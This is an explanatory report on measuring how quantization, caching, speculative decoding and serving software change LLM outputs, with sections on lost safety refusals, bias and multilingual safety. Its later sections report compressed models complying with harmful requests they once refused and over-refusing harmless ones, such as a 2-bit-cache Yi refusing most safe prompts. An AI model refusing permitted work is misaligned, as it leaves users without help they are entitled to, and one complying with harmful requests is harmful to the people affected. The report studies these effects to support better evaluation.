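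Held-out text becomes a less reliable test if developers keep consulting it. Athmaram and colleagues had used their held-out questions while developing their sampling settings, so they repeated the test on the 64 fresh ones. Their best fixed setting removed 74% of the 3-bit model's KL divergence, compared with 73% on the old questions, so they hadn't fitted the settings to those questions.

Unsloth, which publishes quantized models, has described safeguards for its Dynamic 3.0 method. The method chooses which layers to compress less and uses coding, chat and multilingual text for calibration. In its announcement, Unsloth claims that its versions of Qwen3.8 27B keep the baseline's top token "more than 10%" more often than any other publisher's at the same size, but later puts the advantage at "up to" 10%. Its smallest version is 6.2 GB and, by Unsloth's count, keeps about 72% of the top tokens,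 a token flip rate of about 28%.

To check for overfitting, Unsloth measured KL divergence on Wikipedia text and code that it hadn't used for calibration. It reports that its new method is much better than its previous one for small versions but not for bigger ones, where it still uses the old method. It also collected 300 new prompts from coding, command-line and mathematics tests, along with long documents and text in non-Latin scripts. Each model generated 32 tokens per prompt with greedy decoding, and Unsloth compared the output with the baseline's.

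Unlike teacher forcing, this test lets an early change affect what follows, so small differences add up quickly. If two models agreed on 99% of tokens, independently at each position, they would write the same 32 tokens for 72% of prompts, but at 98% agreement the share would fall to 52%. With 300 prompts, the standard error of the 72% share is about 2.6 percentage points.

A test of this length also covers only the opening of a long answer, and the loops that Li and colleagues look for tend to appear late. The prompts are new, but many are of the same kind as the calibration text, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of text, such as legal documents. All of these figures are Unsloth's own claims, but it has published its calibration file, so outsiders can test them.

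### A short protocol

1. Collect a few hundred prompts from the real task and let the baseline answer them. Keep these texts away from any person or tool that chooses compression settings.
2. Run the baseline and each candidate over the same tokens, in the software that will serve the model. Average only over the answers.
3. Compute the output layer in 32 bits and the KL divergence from the logits. If disk space is short, store the 128 most probable tokens and merge the rest.
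4. Compare the baseline with a second run of itself. A candidate whose divergence is no larger than that is indistinguishable from the baseline by this test.
5. Report the mean forward KL divergence, its 99th percentile, total variation and the token flip rate, separately for each kind of text.
6. Resample whole answers to get a 95% interval for the difference between two candidates, and ignore the difference if the interval includes zero. When comparing methods, also ignore differences below 3%.
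7. Let the remaining candidates write complete answers, and count how many get stuck in a loop or reach the length limit. Choose between the survivors by their results on the task.

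## Caching, draft models and other changes to how a model is served

Besides compressing a model, a host can reduce the cost of running it by reusing earlier computations, processing several users' requests together, using a small model to draft the text, or switching to different software. Dutta and colleagues recommend measuring flips and KL divergence for every optimisation that may change a model's output but should not change its users' experience. Their advice applies to most of these changes, but the baseline itself may answer differently under different serving conditions, and a teacher-forced comparison can bypass the part of the system that changed.

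### How often a model disagrees with itself

Greedy decoding on a shared server often gives different text for the same prompt, though it should always give the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that sending Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times produced 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

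The replies differ because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A GPU adds in the same order whenever it processes the same batch of requests, but its software may use another order for a larger or smaller batch. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the changes look random to any one user. When He switched to software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

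Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With the 16-bit format BF16, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the set-ups, equivalent to just under three of the test's 30 problems. On the larger MATH-500, it was 1.0 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on MATH-500.

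They also show one point where two runs chose different tokens. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. A shift of about 3% of the probability, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.002 nats, was enough to change the token.

This disagreement is the noise floor for any flip rate. It reached 2.8% of answers in Kübler and colleagues' repeat runs, so a 3% flip rate after an optimisation would be poor evidence that the optimisation had any effect. Felicio compared two GPU programs running the same uncompressed model and found a different top token at about 0.2% of positions. That is only about two of the 1,024 positions checked, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

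The floor depends on how the server runs as well as on the model. It can be zero when the server handles one request at a time, on one machine, and reuses nothing from earlier requests. An evaluator should use those conditions to measure the effect of an optimisation. To judge whether users will notice the change, the evaluator should compare the flip rate with the floor on the live server.

### Reusing a cached prefix

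As a model processes text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at each layer. It uses this attention cache when processing later tokens, so it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Many servers also reuse the cache when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one, such as a conversation with one message added.

Reusing cached numbers can change the results slightly, though it would change nothing in exact arithmetic. The server computed the cached numbers for its own replies one token at a time, while a fresh computation would process the same tokens in large blocks and so do the additions in a different order.

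Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, measured how often this matters. The main test had 80 tasks in which a model operates software tools, with about ten requests per task. Patodiya used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time. With prefix reuse off, two runs of each of ten configurations agreed on every token and every log-probability. With reuse on, many tasks took a different course than with it off. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp:

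| Share that changed when reuse was on | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks, first runs | 36.2% | 61.3% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Tool tasks, average over ten random orders | 37.4% | 59.5% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| Single mathematics questions | 3.5% | 44.5% | 45.4% | 48.0% |

Each figure compares a model with itself, so together they show that the 4-bit model has a much higher noise floor than its baseline. An evaluator who measures only the baseline's noise floor could blame the rounded weights for changes that caching caused.

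Caching changed the top token's lead by more in the quantized models, typically by 0.16 logits at 4 bits compared with 0.028 at 16 bits, while near-ties were hardly more common. Patodiya then expanded the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file and ran them on the ordinary 16-bit software. With this setup, caching changed the course of only 33% of tasks, about the same as for the original model. So the main cause was the way llama.cpp multiplies 4-bit weights, and other software may behave differently. In vLLM, another serving program, prefix reuse changed 53.8% of tasks for one 16-bit model and 62.5% for another, but Patodiya did not test quantized models there.

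llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that keeps whole past conversations. With it on, simply repeating the 80 tasks changed the course of 31 of them, compared with 1 when it was off. Turning it off made requests 5% slower, whereas recomputing every prompt tripled the time.

The changes had no clear effect on accuracy. In 1,300 answers to mathematics questions, reuse made 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong, a difference well within chance. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, had reported a consistent gain. Accuracy was higher with ordinary caching than with recomputing the whole text at every step in 8 of 9 comparisons. But they stopped each answer after 128 tokens, which would cut many worked solutions short, so their accuracy figures may not reflect how often the model could solve the problem. They also found that every text generated in 16-bit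 arithmetic changed, a far higher share than Patodiya found, though they used different models, different software and a different kind of caching. They found no flipped tokens in 32-bit arithmetic.

Teacher forcing can miss this effect, because if the evaluator runs both versions over the whole text in one pass, neither reads from a cache and they will look identical. A better test replays real requests in their original order, once with cache reuse on and once with it off, and compares the tokens.

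### Compressing the cache or shortening the context

The attention cache grows with the length of the text, and some hosts save memory by storing it in fewer bits. This changes the values used to compute later tokens, so KL divergence and total variation are both suitable measures of its effect. Felicio's tests included 110 cases of cache compression, which caused only about 1.4% fewer token flips than other methods at the same KL divergence.

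The measurement should separate reading the prompt from writing the answer. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, did this for Llama-3.1-8B in *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably*. Each row of the table adds one more form of quantization to those above it:

| Newly quantized part | KL divergence, reading | KL divergence, writing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit model against itself) | 0 | 0.0000013 | 67.6% |
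| Most feed-forward layers | 0.0026 | 0.0029 | 67.5% |
| The other feed-forward layers and attention inputs | 0.0057 | 0.0054 | 67.7% |
| Attention cache | 0.0060 | 0.0077 | 66.5% |
| Attention while reading | 0.0122 | 0.0080 | 66.1% |

Compressing the cache raised KL divergence by 42% while the model generated text, but by only 4% while it read the prompt. Quantizing attention during reading doubled KL divergence in that phase and barely changed it during generation. An average over both phases would hide these differences. The first row is a noise floor, about two thousand times lower than the smallest change from quantization. Measuring a value that low requires the careful arithmetic described earlier.

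When Fireworks compressed the cache, the model's MMLU score fell by 1.2 points. The drop is probably real, although Fireworks dismisses small MMLU differences as noise and considers a KL divergence below 0.007 a sign of high quality. If Fireworks ran all 15,908 questions and 10% of answers flipped, the standard error would be only 0.25 points. Kübler and colleagues' 8-bit cache also lowered the same model's accuracy.

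A host can save more memory by summarising or dropping the older part of a text. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced 1,000 letters of DNA with 10 summary tokens. The model's probabilities for each letter shifted by only about 0.0004 on average, though the error grew on longer sequences.

That may not carry over to language, and an average is a poor guide to this kind of change anyway. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens about a contract, and one of them, a payment date, depends on a page that the host has dropped. Total variation might be close to 1 at the date and 0 everywhere else. The average would be about 0.001, which looks harmless, but the date would be wrong. Evaluators should ask questions whose answers are in the dropped text and count answer flips.

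### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them together. The target can check a few tokens in little more time than it needs to write one, so the text appears sooner if it accepts most of them. Write P for the target's distribution and Q for the draft's. The exact method works like this:

1. The draft model samples a few tokens, say four, each from its own distribution Q.
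2. The target model processes all four in one pass and computes P at each position.
3. Starting from the first token, the system accepts each token v with probability min(1, P(v)/Q(v)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft tokens. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the target rates higher than the draft does, in proportion to P(v) − Q(v).
5. If it accepts all four, it draws a fifth token from the target.

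For example, suppose the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the draft gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, as in the earlier close contest. The system always accepts A and C. It accepts B with probability 0.40/0.48, or five times in six. The draft proposes B in 48% of draws, so the system accepts B in 40% of draws and rejects it in 8%. Only A has a higher probability in the target than in the draft, so A replaces every rejected B. This raises A from 42% to 50%, so the output has exactly the target's probabilities.

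The same argument works for any two distributions. The chance that the draft proposes v and the system accepts it is

Q(v) × min(1, P(v)/Q(v)) = min(P(v), Q(v))

The sum of this over all tokens is the overlap between the two distributions, so the probability of acceptance is one minus the total variation, and the probability of rejection is the total variation. When the draft model gives a token v too little probability, v falls short of its target probability by P(v) − Q(v). These shortfalls also add up to the total variation, so the replacement step fills each one exactly, and v comes out with probability P(v). Felicio credits the identity to Leviathan, Kalman and Matias's 2023 paper on the method.

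With greedy decoding, the system accepts a draft token only if it is the target's top choice. The acceptance rate is then one minus the token flip rate, and the text is the same as the target would produce alone. Under either exact method, the distance between draft and target determines how much time is saved but doesn't affect quality. Rounding can still cause small changes because the target processes several tokens at once. A host should therefore compare the target's output with and without drafting, and check the difference against the noise floor.

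Relaxed acceptance gives up the guarantee to save more time. Suppose the system accepts any token to which the target assigns a probability of at least 5%. In the example all three tokens pass, so the output has the draft's probabilities, the top choice changes from A to B, and total variation from the target is 0.08. The acceptance rate rises from 92% to 100% only because the check no longer rejects any of these tokens. Under a relaxed rule, a high acceptance rate by itself does not show that quality is high. Flip rate and KL divergence are useful if the evaluator measures the final output against the target.

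### Predicting how many drafts pass

Speculative decoding gives total variation a practical test, since its value should predict a measurable rate. Felicio tried this with ten target models and 43 pairs of target and draft, using mathematics questions from GSM8K. In 23 pairs the draft was a compressed copy of the target, and in 20 it was a smaller model from the same family. KL divergence needs a constant to turn it into a flip rate, and the result depends on where that constant comes from:

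| Mean relative error of the prediction | Compressed copy as draft | Smaller model as draft |
|---|---|---|
| Token flips, from total variation | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Token flips, from KL divergence, constant from the same task | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| Token flips, from KL divergence, constant from a broader text collection | 16.6% | 43.5% |
| Acceptance under sampling, from total variation | 1.3% | 1.0% |

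The last row tests whether total variation measured on a fixed text also applies to the positions a model reaches when it samples freely. It doesn't test the identity, which is exact at each position.

The share of proposed tokens accepted is lower than the rate of agreement at single positions, because a rejection also discards the tokens after it in the round. If each of four tokens passes with probability 0.9, the system accepts on average 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 3.1 of them, or 77%. This holds only if disagreements are independent, but Felicio found that they cluster. A new round starts just after a rejection, where another is more likely. Calculations of this kind overestimated the accepted share for all 43 pairs, by a little over 2 percentage points on average.

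Felicio then ran the method in vLLM with two Qwen3 targets, twelve target-draft pairs, and 64 prompts each for mathematics and code. With greedy decoding, total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. The errors for KL divergence were 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code. With sampling, the errors were 1.2% to 7.7% for total variation and 3.1% to 22.7% for KL divergence, but KL divergence was more accurate than total variation on mathematics for both targets.

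Total variation was no better than KL divergence for choosing the fastest draft model. The drafts it selected reached 85% to 100% of the best speed-up, compared with 93% to 100% for KL divergence. Speed also depends on how long each draft takes to run, which neither measure includes.

### After the first changed token

Measures at single positions show how often the next token changes, but not what happens to the rest of the answer. Patodiya's results for the 4-bit Qwen show that a low rate per token can still change most answers. In one run of the 80 tool tasks, prefix reuse changed the top token at 65 of the 9,045 positions where the preceding text was still the same. That is only 0.7%, but each change occurred in a different task, so the output diverged in 65 of the 80 tasks. At that rate, half of all texts would diverge within about 100 tokens and nearly all within 1,000.

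A change has more chances to spread in a task with several steps, because one different token can alter a command whose result becomes part of the next prompt. At 16 bits, prefix reuse changed 3.5% of answers to single mathematics questions. If each task made ten independent requests at that rate, 30% of tasks would change, not far below the 37% that Patodiya measured.

Rounding differences can also change the length of a reasoning model's answers. On AIME problems, Yuan and colleagues found that answer length for the 7-billion-weight reasoning model had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across their 12 set-ups, compared with 211 tokens for an ordinary model of the same size. A user could therefore wait much longer for an answer because of a rounding difference that would barely change the KL divergence.

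Most of these changes in wording don't affect whether the answer is correct. Prefix reuse changed the text of about 515 of Patodiya's 1,300 mathematics answers, but only 20 of those, or 4%, changed between right and wrong. The two answers about Feynman's birthplace are also both correct, since Queens is part of New York City. To measure the effect of a serving change, an evaluator has to let the model finish many answers and compare the differences in their results and lengths with how much the baseline varies between runs.

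### Changing the software or the host

Two hosts can offer the same model under the same name and run it with different software, number formats or settings. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five serving programs with a reference program, using the same 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. These are the GSM8K scores of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model:

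| Program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% |

Ollama's answers differed from the reference's on 27% of the questions, a higher rate than for most compressed models in earlier sections. This was mainly because Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and, by default, penalised the model for repeating words, rather than because of rounding. Removing the token raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7 in a separate test. LMDeploy also added the token, which accounted for 4.7 of the 4.9 points of accuracy it lost.

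A KL divergence calculated from the model's raw logits would miss the repetition penalty, which the software applies afterwards, so the comparison should use the final output that a customer receives. Pape and colleagues also advise researchers to record the host, the exact model name, the date and all settings, and to repeat important tests, since a host can change its system without notice.

Detecting a small difference between hosts can take far fewer requests with output probabilities than with success rates like OpenRouter's. Fireworks gives its customers token probabilities and has urged other hosts to do the same, which would let outsiders compare the hosts directly.

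If a host returns only text, a customer can still estimate the probabilities by requesting a single token many times with sampling on. Suppose one host gives A a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.42, as in the close contest. The customer would need about 600 requests to each host for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With access to the probabilities, one request to each might be enough if the gap is well above the noise floor.

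## Safety refusals, bias and other behaviour that averages can hide

A small average distance from the baseline doesn't show that a compressed model still refuses harmful requests, because such requests are rare. Suppose a model should refuse 1 prompt in 1,000, and compression removes half of those refusals. In a million prompts, 500 answers change, so the overall flip rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues saw far more answers change than that when they reran their baseline.

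An average KL divergence hides the loss in the same way. If the divergence is 0.01 nats on ordinary prompts and 0.5 nats on the roughly one prompt in a thousand that the model should refuse, the refusal prompts raise the overall average by only about 0.0005 nats, to 0.0105. Rebuilding the same compressed model on a different GPU can change the average by the same amount. On Wikipedia articles, which contain no requests to refuse, the average wouldn't rise at all.

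The wording of the first few tokens usually determines whether a reply is a refusal, so averaging over the whole reply makes the change look even smaller, as with the payment date in the earlier contract example.

The main studies of distance from a baseline model weren't designed to find this kind of failure. None of the ten tasks in the preprint by Dutta and colleagues tests refusals or bias, and Qamar and colleagues state that their measures don't establish safety.

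### Refusals lost when the attention cache is compressed

Qamar and colleagues cite *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) as evidence that quantization can destroy a model's safety training while accuracy and perplexity stay effectively unchanged. Xu and colleagues left the weights at 16 bits and compressed only the attention cache. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts and measured the share of the baseline's refusals that turned into compliance.

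Mistral-7B is the best example. With a 4-bit cache, it lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. That is about 0.03 in log-perplexity, the same rise as for the 4-bit Llama-2-13B described earlier, whose KL divergence was also about 0.03 nats. Judged by either perplexity or KL divergence, this Mistral would probably have looked like an ordinary 4-bit model.

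Other models in the study do not fit Qamar and colleagues' description well. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, but its perplexity was already 1,803 times the baseline's at 6 bits, and its score on the instruction-following test IFEval had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%, so either measure would have revealed the damage. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Perplexity can therefore miss a loss of refusals, and it can also rise when a model keeps nearly all of them.

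Xu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the few directions among the model's internal values that refusing seems to depend on. These directions may carry little of the total signal, so perplexity, which reflects errors in all directions, can stay low even when they are badly distorted. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut its lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used only 7% more cache memory.

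The team also found lost refusals in the serving program vLLM with a standard 8-bit cache. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals in one 8-bit format and 7.1% in another. When Qwen with a 4-bit cache checked a draft model's tokens, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, but the share of tokens it accepted still looked plausible. That share compares Qwen only with the draft model, so it doesn't measure how far Qwen has moved from its own baseline.

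### Refusals after the weights are compressed

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, from six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine, the quality score stayed within 2 points of the baseline's or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. A tenth came close to meeting this definition. These are some of the results, where quality means BERTScore, a measure of how similar a text is to a reference answer:

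| Model and format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit K-quant | +2.4 | −12.3 |

In the first row, the quality score rises by 8.5 points after compression, which means the model's text has changed a lot. A distance measure might therefore have detected the problem that the quality score did not show. The Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral results are stronger evidence than the first row because their quality scores barely moved.

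Seven of the eleven GPTQ and AWQ versions refused less often without losing quality, whereas none of the six versions in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit K-quant format, changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, as measured by the model that graded the replies.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit compression can make a model either less or more likely to refuse harmful requests. Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion weights under two conditions. After compression, Qwen2.5-3B fulfilled more harmful requests in one condition, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled fewer in the other, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either.

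Kaya also measured how much less probable each compressed version made the baseline's replies to 200 harmless prompts, which is close to a KL divergence on ordinary text. The table gives the results for the condition in which each model changed. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format, and "half the error" is an experimental version that moves each weight only half as far as 4-bit rounding does.

| Model and version | Rise in loss on harmless replies (nats per token) | Change in harmful requests fulfilled (points) |
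|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, half the error | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.038 | −10.3 |

For both Qwen and Llama, distance from the baseline on harmless text was a poor predictor of refusals. The Qwen model that moved furthest on harmless text was no more harmful than its baseline. The half-error Llama barely moved on harmless text, but its behaviour on harmful requests clearly changed.

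To find out why, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does, but in different patterns. Six random patterns per model changed the share of harmful requests fulfilled by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither clearly different from zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated change, to −3.0 points for Qwen and +3.7 for Llama, and doubling the error made the original change larger. So the size of the error doesn't determine whether a model becomes more or less safe, and two 4-bit versions of one model can differ because their rounding errors point in different directions.

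These models are small, and larger ones may be more robust. Kaya's results for Q4_K_M agree with Kadadekar's, as Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's refusals. But Kaya found nothing that predicts which versions will change, and recommends comparing each one with its original.

### Whether bias rises or only moves

Earlier results on bias were fairly reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found quantization generally safer than pruning, according to the summary in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026). Llama-2 models at 4 bits or more kept or improved their fairness scores.

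Bias scores can hide changed answers just as accuracy does. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized versions of ten models with their baselines on 13 bias datasets. Only 11.4% of the total scores changed significantly after correction for the number of tests, and those scores were about as likely to improve as to get worse. Where the total did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers still flipped on two of the multiple-choice datasets, and 21% flipped on a set of five-turn conversations, where a change in an early turn can affect later ones.

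Changes also cancel out in reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that a 4-bit reward model changed 3.99% of its choices between two answers, while its accuracy moved by 0.03 points.

Quantising a model to 3 bits can increase its overall bias. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. The questions didn't contain enough information to be answered, so the right response was always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times. Going from 16 bits to 3 raised the share of stereotyped answers from 17.5% to 24.2% and lowered the share of "unknown" answers from 76.4% to 63.1%.

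Rath and Maliakkal instead emphasise the questions on which the baseline never gave a stereotyped answer. Between 2.2% and 5.6% of these received at least one at 4 bits, and between 6.0% and 21.1% did at 3 bits. This share starts at zero, so it can only rise, and rerunning the baseline with new random choices would also produce a few stereotyped answers. The 8-bit versions give a rough estimate of that effect, 0.1% to 0.9%, so most of the 4-bit increase is probably real.

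The paper's claim that perplexity misses these changes is too strong. According to its abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3% for all three models at 4 bits, but its table gives rises of 2.8%, 4.0% and 10.5%. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 10% to 83%, which few evaluators would ignore.

Moderate compression had little effect on newer and larger models. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and measured how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, this share stayed within 5 percentage points of the baseline's. In a second test, lightly compressed versions of Qwen differed from the baseline on 9% to 13% of prompts in whether any of five answers endorsed a stereotype, but sampling alone would produce about as many differences.

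At 2.8 bits and below, the share of such rebuttals fell by 25 to 54 points. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range. Some of the most compressed Qwen models mostly repeated the prompt, but a 2.2-bit Gemma model still wrote responses, and its share of rebuttals fell by 27.6 points. Its rate of endorsing the stereotype rose by 16.9 points under one AI grader and by 5.0 under another.

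Standard safety tests barely reflected the size of this change. The 2.2-bit Gemma's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by only 5.7 points, and its BBQ accuracy rose from 98.7% to 100%. A 1-bit model based on Qwen, whose rebuttal rate fell by 28.4 points, still refused 98.8% of harmful requests. Even a separate safety score can therefore miss a change in behaviour that its questions don't cover.

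### Rare groups, languages and facts

Hooker and colleagues had already shown, by pruning image classifiers, that compression can damage some categories much more than others. Hua and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among social groups in BBQ. Across all their quantized models, biased answers about men rose by an average of 1.6 points and those about short people fell by an average of 1.1. For quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the rise was 7 points and the fall was 10.3.

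The most extreme changes were +18.6 points for men and −14.1 for short people. The paper's introduction attributes both to a single model, but the first comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B and the second from Qwen2.5-14B. They were the extremes of many comparisons across models and groups, so chance probably accounts for part of their size. The results show that groups can move in opposite directions, but not that small groups always suffer most.

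The evidence on languages is clearer. Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table gives the share of safe replies before and after 4-bit compression:

| Model and method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
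| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 83.3% → 80.6% | 15.2% → 9.6% | 31.9% → 24.7% |

An English test would have shown no change in the Qwen model, although the model lost 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. The GPTQ Llama is a weaker example because it was visibly damaged: its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test also fell, from 76.5% to 34.7%. Al Hakim and colleagues counted nonsensical replies separately, so some of the replies that stopped being safe may have become nonsense rather than harmful advice.

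The evidence on rare facts is indirect. Compression mostly changes answers that the baseline gave with low confidence, and a model is likely to be less confident about facts that were rare in its training data. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that one model's top option had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions, and that these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the format. Hua and colleagues found the same for bias, where the least certain answers flipped 10% to 21% of the time and the most certain ones less than 2% on most datasets. Answers about rare facts should also flip more often if they are among the uncertain ones, but these studies didn't sort questions by how rare the facts were.

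### Measuring the rare cases separately

The obvious remedy is to calculate flips and KL divergence on safety prompts alone, with separate results for each group and language. In the opening example, this turns a rise of 0.05 points into a flip rate of 50% on those prompts. KL divergence should also be averaged separately over the first few tokens of each reply. In Xu and colleagues' study, the compressed Qwen's text always departed from the baseline's at the first token, while Mistral's departed within the first 31.

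Even on safety prompts, the number of flips doesn't show whether a model has become less safe. In Kaya's 8-bit versions, 3% to 10% of replies switched labels between harmful and not harmful, without a significant change in the total number of harmful replies. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B changed 18.0% of labels and became more harmful, but its Q4_K_M version changed 15.8% with no clear shift. In the same condition, the 4-bit Llama changed 18.5%, with equal numbers of replies switching in each direction.

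The number of flips is easier to predict than their direction. On half of a set of 1,494 questions, Khan and Tiwari measured how compression changed the gap between the top two options. They used this to predict the flip rate on the other half to within 1.3 points at every precision. These weren't safety questions, but the same method could show which refusals are close enough to a tie to be at risk of flipping.

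Kadadekar tried several other warning signs, including changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token and in the internal direction associated with refusing. Neither of these two separated the dangerous versions from the others. A score based on how much the wording of refusals had changed flagged all ten dangerous versions and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But Kadadekar built the score from the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on new ones. Using it also requires generating the model's replies to harmful prompts, though not grading them.

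Separate measurements need many more prompts. With Kaya's flip rate of 18%, Singh's formula gives about 700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 4 points. With 150 prompts, the loss would have to be almost 9 points for the same chance of detection. Kaya compared two versions on 150 prompts and found a difference of 4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −9.3 to +1.3, which includes zero.

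Each group or language needs a sample of this size. An evaluator who checks 20 groups must also allow for 20 chances of a false alarm, which raises the requirement to about 1,500 prompts per group, or 30,000 in total. Al Hakim and colleagues' percentages imply 315 prompts per language. At an 18% flip rate, one run of a test that size would reliably detect only losses of 6 points or more.

### When the safer model is further away

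A distance measure counts a change to a safer answer the same as a change to a less safe one. Al Hakim and colleagues made a version of Llama-3.1-8B that kept the weights most important to safety and fairness at 16 bits and compressed the rest with AWQ. Its share of safe replies in Korean rose from the baseline's 15.2% to 66.1%, so at least half of its replies moved between safe and unsafe. The GPTQ version's share fell to 6.9%, which could happen with only about 8% of replies changing. Choosing the model with fewer flips could therefore mean choosing the less safe one. However, the safer version was only lightly compressed, because 60% of its weights stayed at 16 bits.

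A direct safety test has to count harmful replies from both models and include harmless requests. Kaya's 4-bit Llama looked safer because its rate of fulfilling harmful requests was 10.3 percentage points lower. But its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style was 5.7 points higher, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Xu and colleagues' study, a 9-billion-weight Yi model with a 2-bit cache refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

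The results also depend on who grades the replies. In *QuantiBias*, an AI grader at first counted some answers that only repeated the prompt as endorsements of a stereotype, which would have made the broken models look more biased than they were. Using the same grader for both models doesn't remove every such error. Using an AI grader, Kaya estimated that compression raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies by 6.2 percentage points. When Kaya graded a sample by hand, the estimate was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.
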